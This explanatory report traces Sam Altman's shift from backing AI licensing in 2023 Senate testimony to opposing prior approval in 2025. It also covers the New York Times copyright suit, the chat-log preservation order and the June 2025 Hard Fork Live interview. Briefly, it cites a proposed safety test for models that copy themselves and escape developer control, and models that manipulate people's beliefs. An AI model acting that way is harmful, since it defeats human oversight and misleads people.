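# Sam Altman and Brad Lightcap at Hard Fork Live in June 2025, compared with Altman's 2023 positions

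## 2023: what Altman said about risk, regulation, jobs and copyright

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. He and others started it in 2015 as a nonprofit, and by 2023 it had a for-profit arm and billions of dollars from Microsoft. On 24 June 2025, Altman and Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, gave a live interview in San Francisco to Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, the journalists who host the New York Times technology podcast *Hard Fork*. The four discussed artificial general intelligence, jobs, regulation and the newspaper's copyright suit against OpenAI. Altman had spoken at length about most of these topics in 2023, partly under oath, and those statements can be compared with his later ones to judge whether he changed his mind.

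OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, called it "a weakly defined term" and described a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people, and OpenAI in 2023 used the word for systems beyond AGI. Under licensing, the policy Altman put to Congress that year, a developer needs a government permit to build or release models above a set threshold, and the government can withdraw the permit. Lawmakers can set that threshold by the computing power used to train a model or by what the model can do (a capability threshold).

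### The "worst fears" answer

Altman testified on 16 May 2023 before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the AI industry. The hearing was friendly, and Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them", according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

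In the best-known exchange, Blumenthal quoted a line he attributed to Altman, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, which was a misreading, or at least a generous one. Altman talked about jobs and did not address the threat to humanity's existence. Marcus later told the Senate Judiciary Committee panel that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal invited Altman to reply, and Altman said his worst fears were that the field, the technology and the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he added.

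The answer is thin as a warning of catastrophe, because Altman described no mechanism and did not mention extinction. He was more concrete with Senator Josh Hawley, telling him that models' ability to manipulate and persuade people was one of his "areas of greatest concern", with an election due the next year. Near the end of the Senate Judiciary Committee session, he observed that the senators had spent most of their time on current risks. He thought that was appropriate, but he also wanted time for the problems of more capable systems, which he said were "maybe not super far" away.

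Hawley asked Altman about an open letter, signed by Marcus, that called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Altman told the Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, but that a pause of a set length was the wrong approach. He wanted audits, safety standards that a model must pass before training, and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. He also expected that developers would one day find something they did not understand and would have to stop because of it.

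### A licence for the most capable models

In his opening statement, Altman said the government "might consider" licensing. He was firmer under questioning from Senator Lindsey Graham, who said nobody can simply go and build a nuclear power plant and asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman replied. He agreed that an agency should be able to take the licence away, even if that put a company out of business. IBM's Montgomery disagreed. She told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law should govern particular uses of AI, and when Graham asked if the technology needed its own agency, she said she did not think so.

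The fullest statement of the plan came when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms, in plain English, that they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman gave the Senate Judiciary Committee three:

- a licensing agency, newly created, for any project above "a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke a licence
- safety standards built around dangerous capabilities, with specific tests that a model has to pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control
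- audits by independent experts, outside both the company and the agency, who can say whether a model complies

Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. "I love my current job," Altman said.

That is a demanding scheme, with government approval before release, but Altman narrowed it considerably in his answers to other senators. Any fair comparison with his later views has to start from the narrower version. Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not picture a licensing scheme vast enough to cover this technology, and pointed out that companies could be made to label AI-generated images without one. Altman agreed. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that licensing was for the approach to AGI, which "may take a long time", and "not for what these models are capable of today".

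Senator Jon Ossoff then pressed Altman on which AI models should require a licence. Altman said the easiest way to set a threshold was by the computing power that goes into a model, but lawmakers would have to keep adjusting the number and lower it as researchers found more efficient methods. He preferred thresholds based on capabilities, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. He said startups, individual researchers and open-source projects (which publish their models for anyone to use) could continue under a lighter framework if they stayed below the threshold. Ossoff asked for examples of capabilities that should trigger a licence. Altman was reluctant to improvise, but gave the Senate Judiciary Committee two: a model that could help create novel biological agents, and a model that could "persuade, manipulate, influence a person's behavior or a person's beliefs".

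The persuasion example fits poorly with what he had said to Hirono. If persuasion is enough to require a licence, and Altman was already nervous about persuasive models in the 2024 election, then the models of 2023 were not clearly below the licensing threshold. He was speaking off the cuff, and said so, so it would be unfair to read much into the example. But it shows how much of the policy depended on a threshold that nobody had yet defined.

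His prepared text was also milder than his answer to Graham. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" above a crucial threshold of capabilities, along with incentives to comply. Registration can be much less demanding than licensing, because a developer may only have to tell the government about a model, without waiting for permission. He wanted rules flexible enough to adapt to new technical developments, and proposed that a broad range of experts and organisations regularly update the standards for testing and disclosure. He also wanted policymakers to consider how licensing could work across borders.

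The obvious objection is that a licence which a rich company can afford, and a poor one cannot, protects the rich company. Marcus raised it at the hearing as regulatory capture, the tendency of a regulator to end up serving the firms it oversees. He warned the Senate Judiciary Committee of a regime that looked like action while "we just keep out the little players". Hawley thought capture the normal fate of agencies, and suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead. (Altman thought they already could, but said clearer laws would "definitely" be good.)

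Altman had answered the objection just before Marcus made it. He told Senator Peter Welch at the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead. He warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't", and against slowing American industry so much that China moved ahead. This approach would protect a small firm that meant to stay small, but a startup trying to build a leading model would need a licence just as it began to compete with OpenAI. Altman's other remarks suggest this would not have troubled him much. He told Senator Cory Booker that few companies could afford to work at the leading edge anyway, and that having fewer of them to watch brought "benefits and danger".

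### Superintelligence, extinction and the EU

Six days after the hearing, Altman and fellow OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post that went much further than his testimony. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and carry out as much productive activity as one of the largest corporations of the time. They also wrote of "the possibility of existential risk", a phrase Altman had not used at the hearing.

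They expected that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. It would have authority over any project above a set threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power, and it could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. OpenAI suggested that companies could start by adopting parts of this voluntarily, and that individual countries could follow. The leading developers would also have to coordinate, either in a joint project set up by major governments or under an agreed limit on how fast frontier AI capability could grow each year, which was the most restrictive proposal Altman put his name to that spring.

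The three men were just as explicit that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below a significant threshold without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". To them, the risks of existing systems seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies. They also argued against trying to stop superintelligence altogether, because this would take something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then. OpenAI's position therefore matched what Altman had told Hirono, which was that strict control should wait for systems that did not yet exist and developers should have a fairly free hand until then.

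On 30 May Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Its signatories, among them leading AI researchers and the heads of rival laboratories, held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Marcus had failed to get such a plain answer from Altman two weeks earlier. Signing the statement did not commit Altman to any particular law.

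Altman took a different attitude toward the European Union's AI Act, a broad statute then being drafted that sorts AI systems by risk. On 24 May, he said OpenAI could "cease operating" in the EU if it was unable to comply, Perrigo (2023) reported in TIME's *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*. His fuller remarks, made on a panel at University College London, were less of an ultimatum than the headline. "We will try. But there are technical limits to what's possible," he said, according to ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations*. But he told Reuters that the current draft "would be overregulating", and that he had heard lawmakers were going to pull it back.

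Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, took it as a threat. "There is no point in attempting blackmail," he wrote on Twitter, as Malay Mail (2023) reported. By that Friday, Altman was saying that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had "no plans to leave". DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* called this a U-turn.

The more damaging story came out in June, when Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, cited documents showing that the company had worked to weaken the act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. According to a passage of the article in Slashdot's *OpenAI Lobbied the EU To Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), OpenAI repeatedly argued to European officials during 2022 that they should not treat its general-purpose systems as "high risk", a label that would have brought strict legal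 duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. Those systems included GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, and the image generator DALL-E 2.

Was this hypocrisy? Partly, I would say, if the report allowed itself a first person; the evidence supports a more limited charge.

Altman had told the Senate Judiciary Committee panel that licensing was for future systems, which is consistent with opposing strict duties on GPT-3. His other answers are less consistent with that opposition. When Blumenthal proposed independent testing labs and public scorecards for AI models, Altman called it "a great idea", and he had existing models in mind. A year earlier, his company had been resisting a legal label that carried transparency duties for such models.

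### Jobs

Altman told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he expected a significant impact on jobs and that its shape was "very difficult to predict". He called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature" and said it was good at "tasks, not jobs", and that people were already using it to do parts of their work faster. He also said it would "entirely automate away some jobs" and create new ones that OpenAI believed would be much better.

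Altman was optimistic because technology has been changing work for a very long time, and as machines take over old tasks, people raise their expectations and move on to more ambitious projects. Marcus told the Senate Judiciary Committee that new professions had always appeared before, but that past performance was no guarantee, and that AGI would replace a large fraction of human jobs, perhaps in fifty years. Altman granted that "the landscape will change" with very powerful systems, but said he was more optimistic about human creativity. His reply left open whether people would still be needed for the new jobs. They were needed in the past because they could do those jobs better than machines could, but AGI, as OpenAI itself describes it, might do the new jobs too.

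Altman wanted a partnership between industry and government to soften AI's effect on jobs, "but mostly action by government". In his written testimony, he expected AI to raise productivity in the near term while creating, changing and displacing jobs, and said OpenAI was still trying to learn the proportions. The company was funding research into possible remedies, such as modernised unemployment insurance and adjustment assistance for workers displaced by AI. He did not estimate how many jobs would be lost or when.

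That December, Lightcap told CNBC that the overhyped aspect of AI was the idea that it could deliver "substantive business change" in "one fell swoop" (Business Today, 2023). Techzine's *OpenAI’s COO says AI can’t deliver “substantive business change” immediately* summarized his view as being that many business leaders overestimated what generative AI could do in the short term and that the technology needed more time. His remark carries some weight because he was lowering the expectations of his own customers. He was talking about businesses, though, and made no forecast about employment.

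### Creators, newspapers and user data

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had asked ChatGPT for a song in the style of Garth Brooks and wanted to know who would pay Brooks. Altman told the Senate Judiciary Committee that "creators deserve control over how their creations are used", and that giving them "significant upside benefit" was the right thing to do whatever the law said. Blackburn asked him to commit to not training models on copyrighted songs without the artists' consent. He did not make the commitment, and replied that Jukebox, the OpenAI music generator she had mentioned, was a research release and not a product. He had no payment scheme to offer because OpenAI was still asking artists what they wanted.

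In his written testimony, Altman said that OpenAI trained its models on publicly available content, licensed content and material from human reviewers. Much publicly available content is under copyright, so "control" meant something weaker than permission in advance.

Senator Amy Klobuchar made the same complaint on behalf of local newspapers, saying they needed to be paid for their content and not "have it stolen". Altman called a vibrant national media "critically important" and said he hoped OpenAI's tools would help news organisations. He also told the Senate Judiciary Committee that GPT-4's training had ended in 2021, which made it a poor way to find recent news. That is relevant to whether a chatbot competes with today's paper, but not to whether OpenAI owed anything for the old articles, the question The New York Times took to court seven months later.

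Altman was clearer about personal data. When Ossoff asked what a national privacy law should contain, Altman said he was no expert, but that people should be able to keep companies from using their data and that it "should be easy to delete your data". He meant what users type into a system like ChatGPT. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that material on the public web was different, because models with web access could find and link to it even if they had not been trained on it. ChatGPT users could already delete single conversations or a whole account, which Altman counted among OpenAI's privacy protections.

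### The first *Hard Fork* interview

Altman recorded his first interview for Roose and Newton's podcast on 15 November 2023. He had suggested a conversation about AI's long-term future when he and Newton ran into each other a few days before OpenAI's developer conference. Newton wrote in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* that the hosts had asked about copyright, open-source development, building AI responsibly and avoiding worst-case scenarios. In the Senate, Altman had been vaguest about copyright and the worst case.

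On Friday OpenAI's board fired Altman. By Monday afternoon, Platformer reported, more than 95 percent of the company's employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless he and Brockman returned. Newton, who published the interview that day, saw the affair as a sign of a fundamental tension within OpenAI over how fast to develop AI. Altman returned as chief executive within days.

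## December 2023 to June 2025: the Times lawsuit and OpenAI's position on regulation

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in Manhattan on 27 December 2023, five weeks after Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive. The case was still ongoing when two of the newspaper's podcast hosts interviewed Altman and Lightcap eighteen months later.

### What the Times alleged

According to the law firm Akin Gump's *New York Times Accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of Copyright Infringement* (2023), the Times alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft trained GPT models on unauthorised copies of its work, and that "memorized" copies remain in the models' parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The newspaper also alleged that the models reproduce its articles for users. Bloomberg's *New York Times Sues Microsoft, OpenAI for Copyright Breaches* (2023) reported that the Times said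 millions of its articles had been copied and put the damages in the billions of dollars, without naming a sum.

OpenAI's main defence is fair use, which in American copyright law allows some uses of protected work without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it was used, and the effect on the market for the original. A court could treat training and outputs differently. It might accept that a model that learns patterns from an article is doing something new with it. Fair use is harder to argue when a chatbot gives a reader the article itself, because the reader then has less reason to pay the newspaper.

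OpenAI (2024) replied publicly on 8 January that training on publicly available internet material is fair use, and said it let publishers opt out anyway "because it's the right thing to do". The Times had opted out in August 2023, five months after OpenAI released GPT-4 and too late to keep its articles out of that model. OpenAI called word-for-word repetition, or "regurgitation", a rare bug. It accused the newspaper of manipulating prompts, often by pasting in long excerpts, to make the model recite old articles that other websites had already copied. The two sides had been negotiating until 19 December over a deal to display Times reporting in ChatGPT, and OpenAI said it learned of the suit from reading the Times.

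OpenAI also argued that no single source, the Times included, matters much to a model's training. That may well be true, but it would be equally true of every other publisher, and a model has to learn from some of them. Ian Crosby, the newspaper's lead lawyer, took the post as an admission that OpenAI had used the Times's work to build ChatGPT. He told Metz (2024), in *OpenAI accuses New York Times of ‘not telling the full story’*, that building substitutes for the newspaper's journalism "without permission or payment" was "not fair use by any measure".

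Altman said at the Times's own DealBook conference in December 2024 that the newspaper was on the wrong side of history. He also said creators needed new ways to earn money from AI, much as he had told senators in 2023.

### The fight over deleted chats

To prove that ChatGPT reproduces Times articles for users, the newspaper needs the output logs, which store users' prompts and the model's answers. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of these conversations, but it purges conversations within 30 days if users delete them, delete their accounts, or use Temporary Chat, a mode that leaves no history. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it had explained these practices to the newspaper's lawyers in February 2024 and heard no objection for ten months.

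In January 2025 the Times asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, to order OpenAI to preserve all user output data. OpenAI called the request "extraordinary", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pushes Back on NYT Request to Preserve User Output Data* (2025). Wang refused to order this, but she asked whether the company could set aside or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. She asked for the legal reason "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

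The news plaintiffs came back in May. They were the Times, eight regional newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom. With their letter, Rothwell Figg's *Request for Permission to File Supplemental Letter* (2025), they sent an analysis by a consultant, Lillian Dai, of how many conversations OpenAI had destroyed since the suit began. (The public copy has her key figures blacked out.)

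On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) told OpenAI to save every output log it would normally have erased, and to store those logs separately, until further notice. The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. Wang noted that OpenAI had still not said whether it would save the data without an order, and that the volume of deleted conversations now looked significant.

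Deleted chats could matter even though OpenAI had tens of billions of others. In January, Wang had put to the company the hypothetical case of a reader who finds a way to get Times articles out of ChatGPT without paying, then hears about the lawsuit and deletes everything. If such readers delete more than other people do, the surviving logs and any sample of them will understate the copying. Wang declined to reconsider the order on 16 May, writing that OpenAI had not dealt with this possibility.

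OpenAI did address this in June, telling the district judge that the plaintiffs had no evidence that ordinary users read newspapers this way, let alone that they hid the evidence. OpenAI said the plaintiffs' examples came from paid experts, and that one set of prompts included threats to murder a kitten and start a thermonuclear war unless the model completed an article verbatim. The company also calculated that, by the plaintiffs' implicit admission, at least 99.994 percent of the data had nothing to do with their claims. That would still allow up to 60,000 relevant conversations in every billion.

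OpenAI's argument about business customers was stronger. Developers who use its models through the API, which lets other software send requests to a model, cannot delete particular logs early. OpenAI deletes them all after 30 days. The order applied to the API too, even though developers could not have selectively deleted logs there to hide evidence.

The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro versions, as well as Team, a version for small groups. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, the versions for large organisations and universities. It also didn't affect API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stored their data.

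At a hearing on 27 May, Wang tried to ease concerns about the order, saying it was "not forever" and that nobody would make the data public, Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported. She also endorsed OpenAI's idea of checking whether the deleted chats differed from the rest. Under OpenAI's *Proposed Order* (2025), the company would draw two random samples of five million records each from a month of American consumer chats, one from all the chats and one excluding Temporary Chats and anything a user had deleted. OpenAI would count how often the newspapers' names, web addresses and the word "paywall" appeared in each sample. If the counts did not materially differ, the order would end. The test could not show copying, since people mention newspapers for many reasons, but it was an easy way to find out whether many users resembled Wang's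 hypothetical reader.

On 5 June, Lightcap publicly criticised the demand in OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). He called it "sweeping and unnecessary" and an overreach, and said it "fundamentally conflicts with the privacy commitments we have made to our users". He had a fair point, since OpenAI had promised to erase deleted chats within 30 days, and Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that deleting one's data should be easy. Users who had confided something to ChatGPT and then deleted it had no part in the lawsuit and could not opt out of the order.

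But the post was also advocacy. Nine days after Wang had said the order would not last forever, Lightcap wrote that the plaintiffs wanted OpenAI to keep the data "indefinitely". He did not explain her worry about biased evidence. In the questions and answers below his statement, OpenAI asked whether the order broke European privacy law but answered only that it had to comply. It did tell users that the saved chats were in a separate, secure system, that only a small legal and security team could access them, and that the Times would not automatically receive them.

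The plaintiffs used that last point in a June memo, quoted in MediaPost's *News Plaintiffs Dig In*. They argued that no data was leaving OpenAI, so it was hard to see whose privacy the order invaded. OpenAI had always warned in its own policy that legal duties could override deletion. The plaintiffs doubted that storage was a great burden for a company already keeping tens of billions of conversations. They also said OpenAI had added filters after the suit began that made their articles harder to elicit, so old logs were now the best evidence of what ChatGPT used to do.

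OpenAI's objection went to Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case. On 20 June, Stein agreed to hear argument on the 26th (Stein, 2025, *In re OpenAI*), so the order was in force and under challenge on the night of the taping.

### From a federal licence to voluntary partnership

While OpenAI fought the Times in court, it was changing what it asked of governments. In 2023 Altman had proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. California State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, tested his support for regulation. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that the bill called for extra safety checks on models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety and security protocols against critical harms, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, and answer to the state's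 attorney general. The bill did not create a licence, so in that respect it would have placed fewer demands on OpenAI than Altman's own proposal.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote that weapons risks were a matter of national security, which federal agencies, unlike states, had the expertise to handle. He argued that if states competed for the few qualified people, everyone's oversight would get worse. He also warned that the bill could drive engineers out of California, and he preferred federal policy to "a patchwork of state laws". He still supported President Biden's executive order on AI and a bill in Congress to put the US AI Safety Institute, a new federal testing body, on a firmer footing. He wrote that states could keep to narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

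Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since Kwon had argued almost entirely about which government should act. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, were harsher. They pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but was opposing it now that lawmakers had proposed some. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

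OpenAI's *Economic Blueprint* of 13 January 2025, published a week before President Trump took office, called for a voluntary pathway for companies to work with the federal government, rather than the binding federal rules that Kwon's words had suggested OpenAI would seek. OpenAI developed the idea in a submission of 13 March to the White House, where Trump's staff were preparing an AI Action Plan. In it, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed a federal partnership that companies would join on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The government would test models with them, help develop technical standards and share intelligence about threats. Participating companies would also get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. He gave SB 1047 as an example.

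This is federal preemption, in which a national law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject and usually sets a national standard in their place. Even Dean Ball, then at the libertarian-leaning Mercatus Center, told The Verge (2025) that OpenAI's version "confuses me a little bit", and the article noted that it contained no national framework to replace the state laws.

State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year, and Lehane argued that the resulting laws would be easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. He wrote that the R1 model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed that America's lead was narrow. He also applied this argument to copyright, in much stronger terms than OpenAI had used in January 2024. If Chinese developers could train on everything and American ones lost fair use, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". He asked the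 government to monitor court cases and weigh in where "pro-innovation principles" were at risk. He named no case, but the Times's suit was an obvious candidate.

### "Disastrous"

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, opened by attacking European regulation and praising Washington's "light touch" with the early internet. For AI, a light touch means few binding rules and no government approval before a company releases a model. Altman told the committee he was "very inspired" by Cruz's remarks and added, "I do not want to live in Europe either", according to the committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025).

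Cruz then asked how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said, in Coconote's transcript of the hearing. In 2023 he had wanted an agency that could withhold licences, which are a form of prior approval. Cruz's question was loaded, and Altman might have favoured a lighter process, but he did not mention licensing in his prepared statement or offer Cruz a milder version of it.

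Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to support AI standards. The other three said yes. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). Two months earlier, OpenAI had asked the government to coordinate such standards. Altman also called for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, compared this with his open embrace of regulation two years before.

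Altman's prepared statement to the Senate Commerce Committee makes it harder to call his position consistent. In 2023 he had defended licensing as a measure for when AGI was approaching, which might take a long time. In the statement, he said OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. By his 2023 reasoning, the time for licensing was getting close.

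Congress was meanwhile considering a measure close to what Lehane had asked for. On 22 May the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill with a clause that would stop states and cities for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decision systems. Budget bills of this kind may include only provisions that affect federal money, so Cruz rewrote the clause in the Senate to make the moratorium a condition of federal broadband funding. Neither version set national safety rules for AI developers. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, argued in the Times on 5 June that a ten-year ban was too blunt for a technology moving so fast, and proposed a national transparency standard instead. The Senate had not yet voted when Altman and Lightcap went on stage.

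The forecaster Peter Wildeford guessed that Altman had changed his mind because he was "doing his best to represent his business and fit in with the vibes", in a comment reproduced in the newsletter thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. OpenAI explained the change by pointing to China. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, reported that Altman stressed at the hearing that America must not be "slowed down", and described the panel as largely friendly and deferential.

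The dates help to separate these explanations. OpenAI fought SB 1047 while Biden was president, so the change of administration cannot explain its hostility to state laws. Commercial interest can explain it, as can a sincere dislike of fifty different sets of rules. In August 2024 the company still praised Biden's executive order and asked for federal regulation, but by January 2025, between Trump's election and his inauguration, it was proposing a voluntary scheme. The change of administration explains this shift better than competition with China does, because Altman had already warned in 2023 that regulation could let China get ahead and had asked for licensing anyway. DeepSeek made that worry more pressing, but the political situation had changed more than the argument about China.

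### Two forecasts before the taping

Roose and Newton also had two recent predictions to ask about. On 28 May Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He thought unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent, and expected job losses in fields such as technology, finance, law and consulting. Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics* contrasted his jobs forecast with OpenAI's view.

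Amodei reasoned that within a few years AI models had gone from roughly the level of a good school pupil to that of a good graduate, and so could do much of the work firms hire graduates to do. Most people still used AI to help with their work, but he expected companies to move toward having AI agents do the work by themselves. He expected employers to stop filling vacancies and then start replacing people, too quickly for workers to adjust as they had to earlier technologies. He said that AI companies and governments were "sugar-coating" this, and that those building the technology had a duty to be honest about it.

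Amodei's forecast is weakest on the speed of adoption. A model that can do a junior analyst's tasks does not replace the analyst until the firm has reorganised around it, and Lightcap had warned in 2023 that businesses do not change all at once. Amodei also sells the technology he was warning about, though a forecast of mass unemployment is an unlikely way to promote it.

Altman published his essay "The Gentle Singularity" on 10 June. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote. A takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up and leads on to superintelligence. He put dates on what would come next:

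- 2025 had already brought agents that could do real cognitive work, and had changed computer programming for good.
- 2026 would likely bring systems that could arrive at novel insights.
- 2027 might bring robots that could do tasks in the real world.

The list closely follows the one he had given the Senate Commerce Committee in May, which ran from agents in 2025 to scientific breakthroughs in 2026 and robotics in 2027. In both, he hedged more about the later dates. His prepared statement to the senators had not mentioned job losses, but in the essay he expected "whole classes of jobs going away". He thought the world would grow rich enough, fast enough, to consider policies it could never have afforded before, and that people would find new things to do, as they had after the industrial revolution. On safety, he wanted developers to solve the alignment problem, which he described as getting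 AI systems to act reliably on what people really want over the long term. They should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country held too much of it. He did not propose licensing developers or creating an agency to inspect their work.

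## 24 June 2025: what Altman and Lightcap said on stage

Platformer reported that nearly 700 people filled the SF Jazz Center, a San Francisco concert hall, for the podcast's first live taping. Roose and Newton opened the show with their disclosures. Roose works for the Times and Newton is an independent contractor, but neither had any part in the paper's lawsuit. Newton's boyfriend works at Anthropic, which was relevant because the hosts planned to ask about Amodei's jobs forecast.

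### An early entrance

Backstage, Altman asked for interesting questions only, and Newton told him he was free to troll the hosts. "I don't strike first," Altman said. "But I do strike back." The hosts then went on stage, where they planned to spend five or six minutes thanking their families and summarizing OpenAI's recent news. Roose also planned to explain that he could not discuss the lawsuit. They had barely started when Altman and Lightcap walked on, saying that someone had pushed them out. The hosts said in an introduction recorded later for the Hard Fork episode that nobody had pushed them, and called the early entrance "a power move".

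Altman soon asked whether they were going to talk about "where you sue us because you don't like user privacy". This was wrong, since the Times had sued over copyright in 2023 and did not ask for the deleted chats until more than a year later. He was right, though, when he said the newspaper wanted OpenAI to keep users' logs even if they had chatted in a private mode or asked the company to delete them. The preservation order did require that. He said OpenAI would fight out the rest of the case but cared a great deal about the precedent for privacy.

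Altman pressed Roose for a personal opinion of the suit. Roose said people should read the filings and make up their own minds, then remarked that it must be hard to see other people use your data in ways you never wanted. Altman did not answer the point. (The transcript has no speaker labels, but PC Gamer's *OpenAI execs whine about the New York Times lawsuit and user privacy* attributes the remark to Roose.) Roose's joke equated published articles with deleted conversations, and Altman had told senators in 2023 that public and private data were different. Still, the Times could not opt out of GPT-4's training, much as ChatGPT's users could not opt out of the preservation order.

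The press enjoyed the exchange more than the rest of the interview. Al-Sibai, in *Journalists Just Roasted Sam Altman To His Face*, judged that the Times had won it, but wrongly wrote that the judge's order gave the newspaper access to all of OpenAI's chat logs. The order only required OpenAI to keep them. A report from the hall, which Picciano reposted in *OpenAI's Sam Altman versus The New York Times*, noted that the brash opening lasted only a few minutes. Altman wrote to the hosts that night to apologise, saying he had been "such an asshole". Newton accepted the apology and thought the interview more illuminating than the bland talking points he usually hears from executives. He also took Altman's entrance as a sign that Altman now followed only his own rules.

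The hosts began by asking about Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who was trying to hire OpenAI's researchers. Asked whether Zuckerberg really believed in superintelligence, Lightcap said, "I think he believes he's superintelligent." Altman and Lightcap said they felt good about keeping their staff. Within days, Zuckerberg had hired at least four of OpenAI's researchers, according to Platformer. Later, Altman admitted to "points of tension" with Microsoft, whose consent OpenAI needed for its planned conversion to a for-profit company, but said the partnership had been wonderfully good for both sides.

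### Takeoff and superintelligence

Two weeks earlier, Altman had written in *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff had started. One of the hosts said readers had wondered whether OpenAI was hiding a superintelligence in the basement, and asked Altman why he wrote the essay and when the world had passed the point of no return.

Altman said there was no superintelligence in the basement. He had written the essay because people adapt so quickly that they lose sight of how much has changed. Five years earlier, he said, most experts mocked anyone who thought it was even plausible to work toward AGI, and now people carried "PhD level intelligence" in their pockets and thought little of it. OpenAI had once tried telling the world that AGI was coming, but "no one cared" until it released a product. Altman said many years of "extreme progress" were "pretty much on lock", and that models would become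 capable of meaningful science and AI research.

That last ability matters most to a takeoff, because models that can do AI research could help build better models, which could then do better research. But Altman said it was still to come. As evidence about the present, he said AI had come much further than people expected in 2020. That shows progress had been fast, but not that it was speeding up or leading to superintelligence. He never said when the point of no return had been.

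Lightcap was at first more cautious about what superintelligence would change. He said OpenAI's staff often debated what would happen if they woke up one day with an incredibly powerful system, and had come to agree that the world probably would not be different that day. People and companies would still have to work the technology into their lives. But his personal measure of business in the superintelligence age was radical. It was a one-person company with billions of dollars in revenue, in which the work of salespeople, engineers and accountants was "built into the system". He presented this as a gain in agency for the founder. Such a company would employ nobody else, which fits awkwardly with what he said about employment later in the same half-hour.

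Altman hoped everyone would soon have many copies of o3 running all the time, reading messages, drafting replies and picking up unfinished tasks. o3 was then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, a type of model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Altman would still approve each action himself, and did not want to go to sleep and have o3 "just start taking actions for me".

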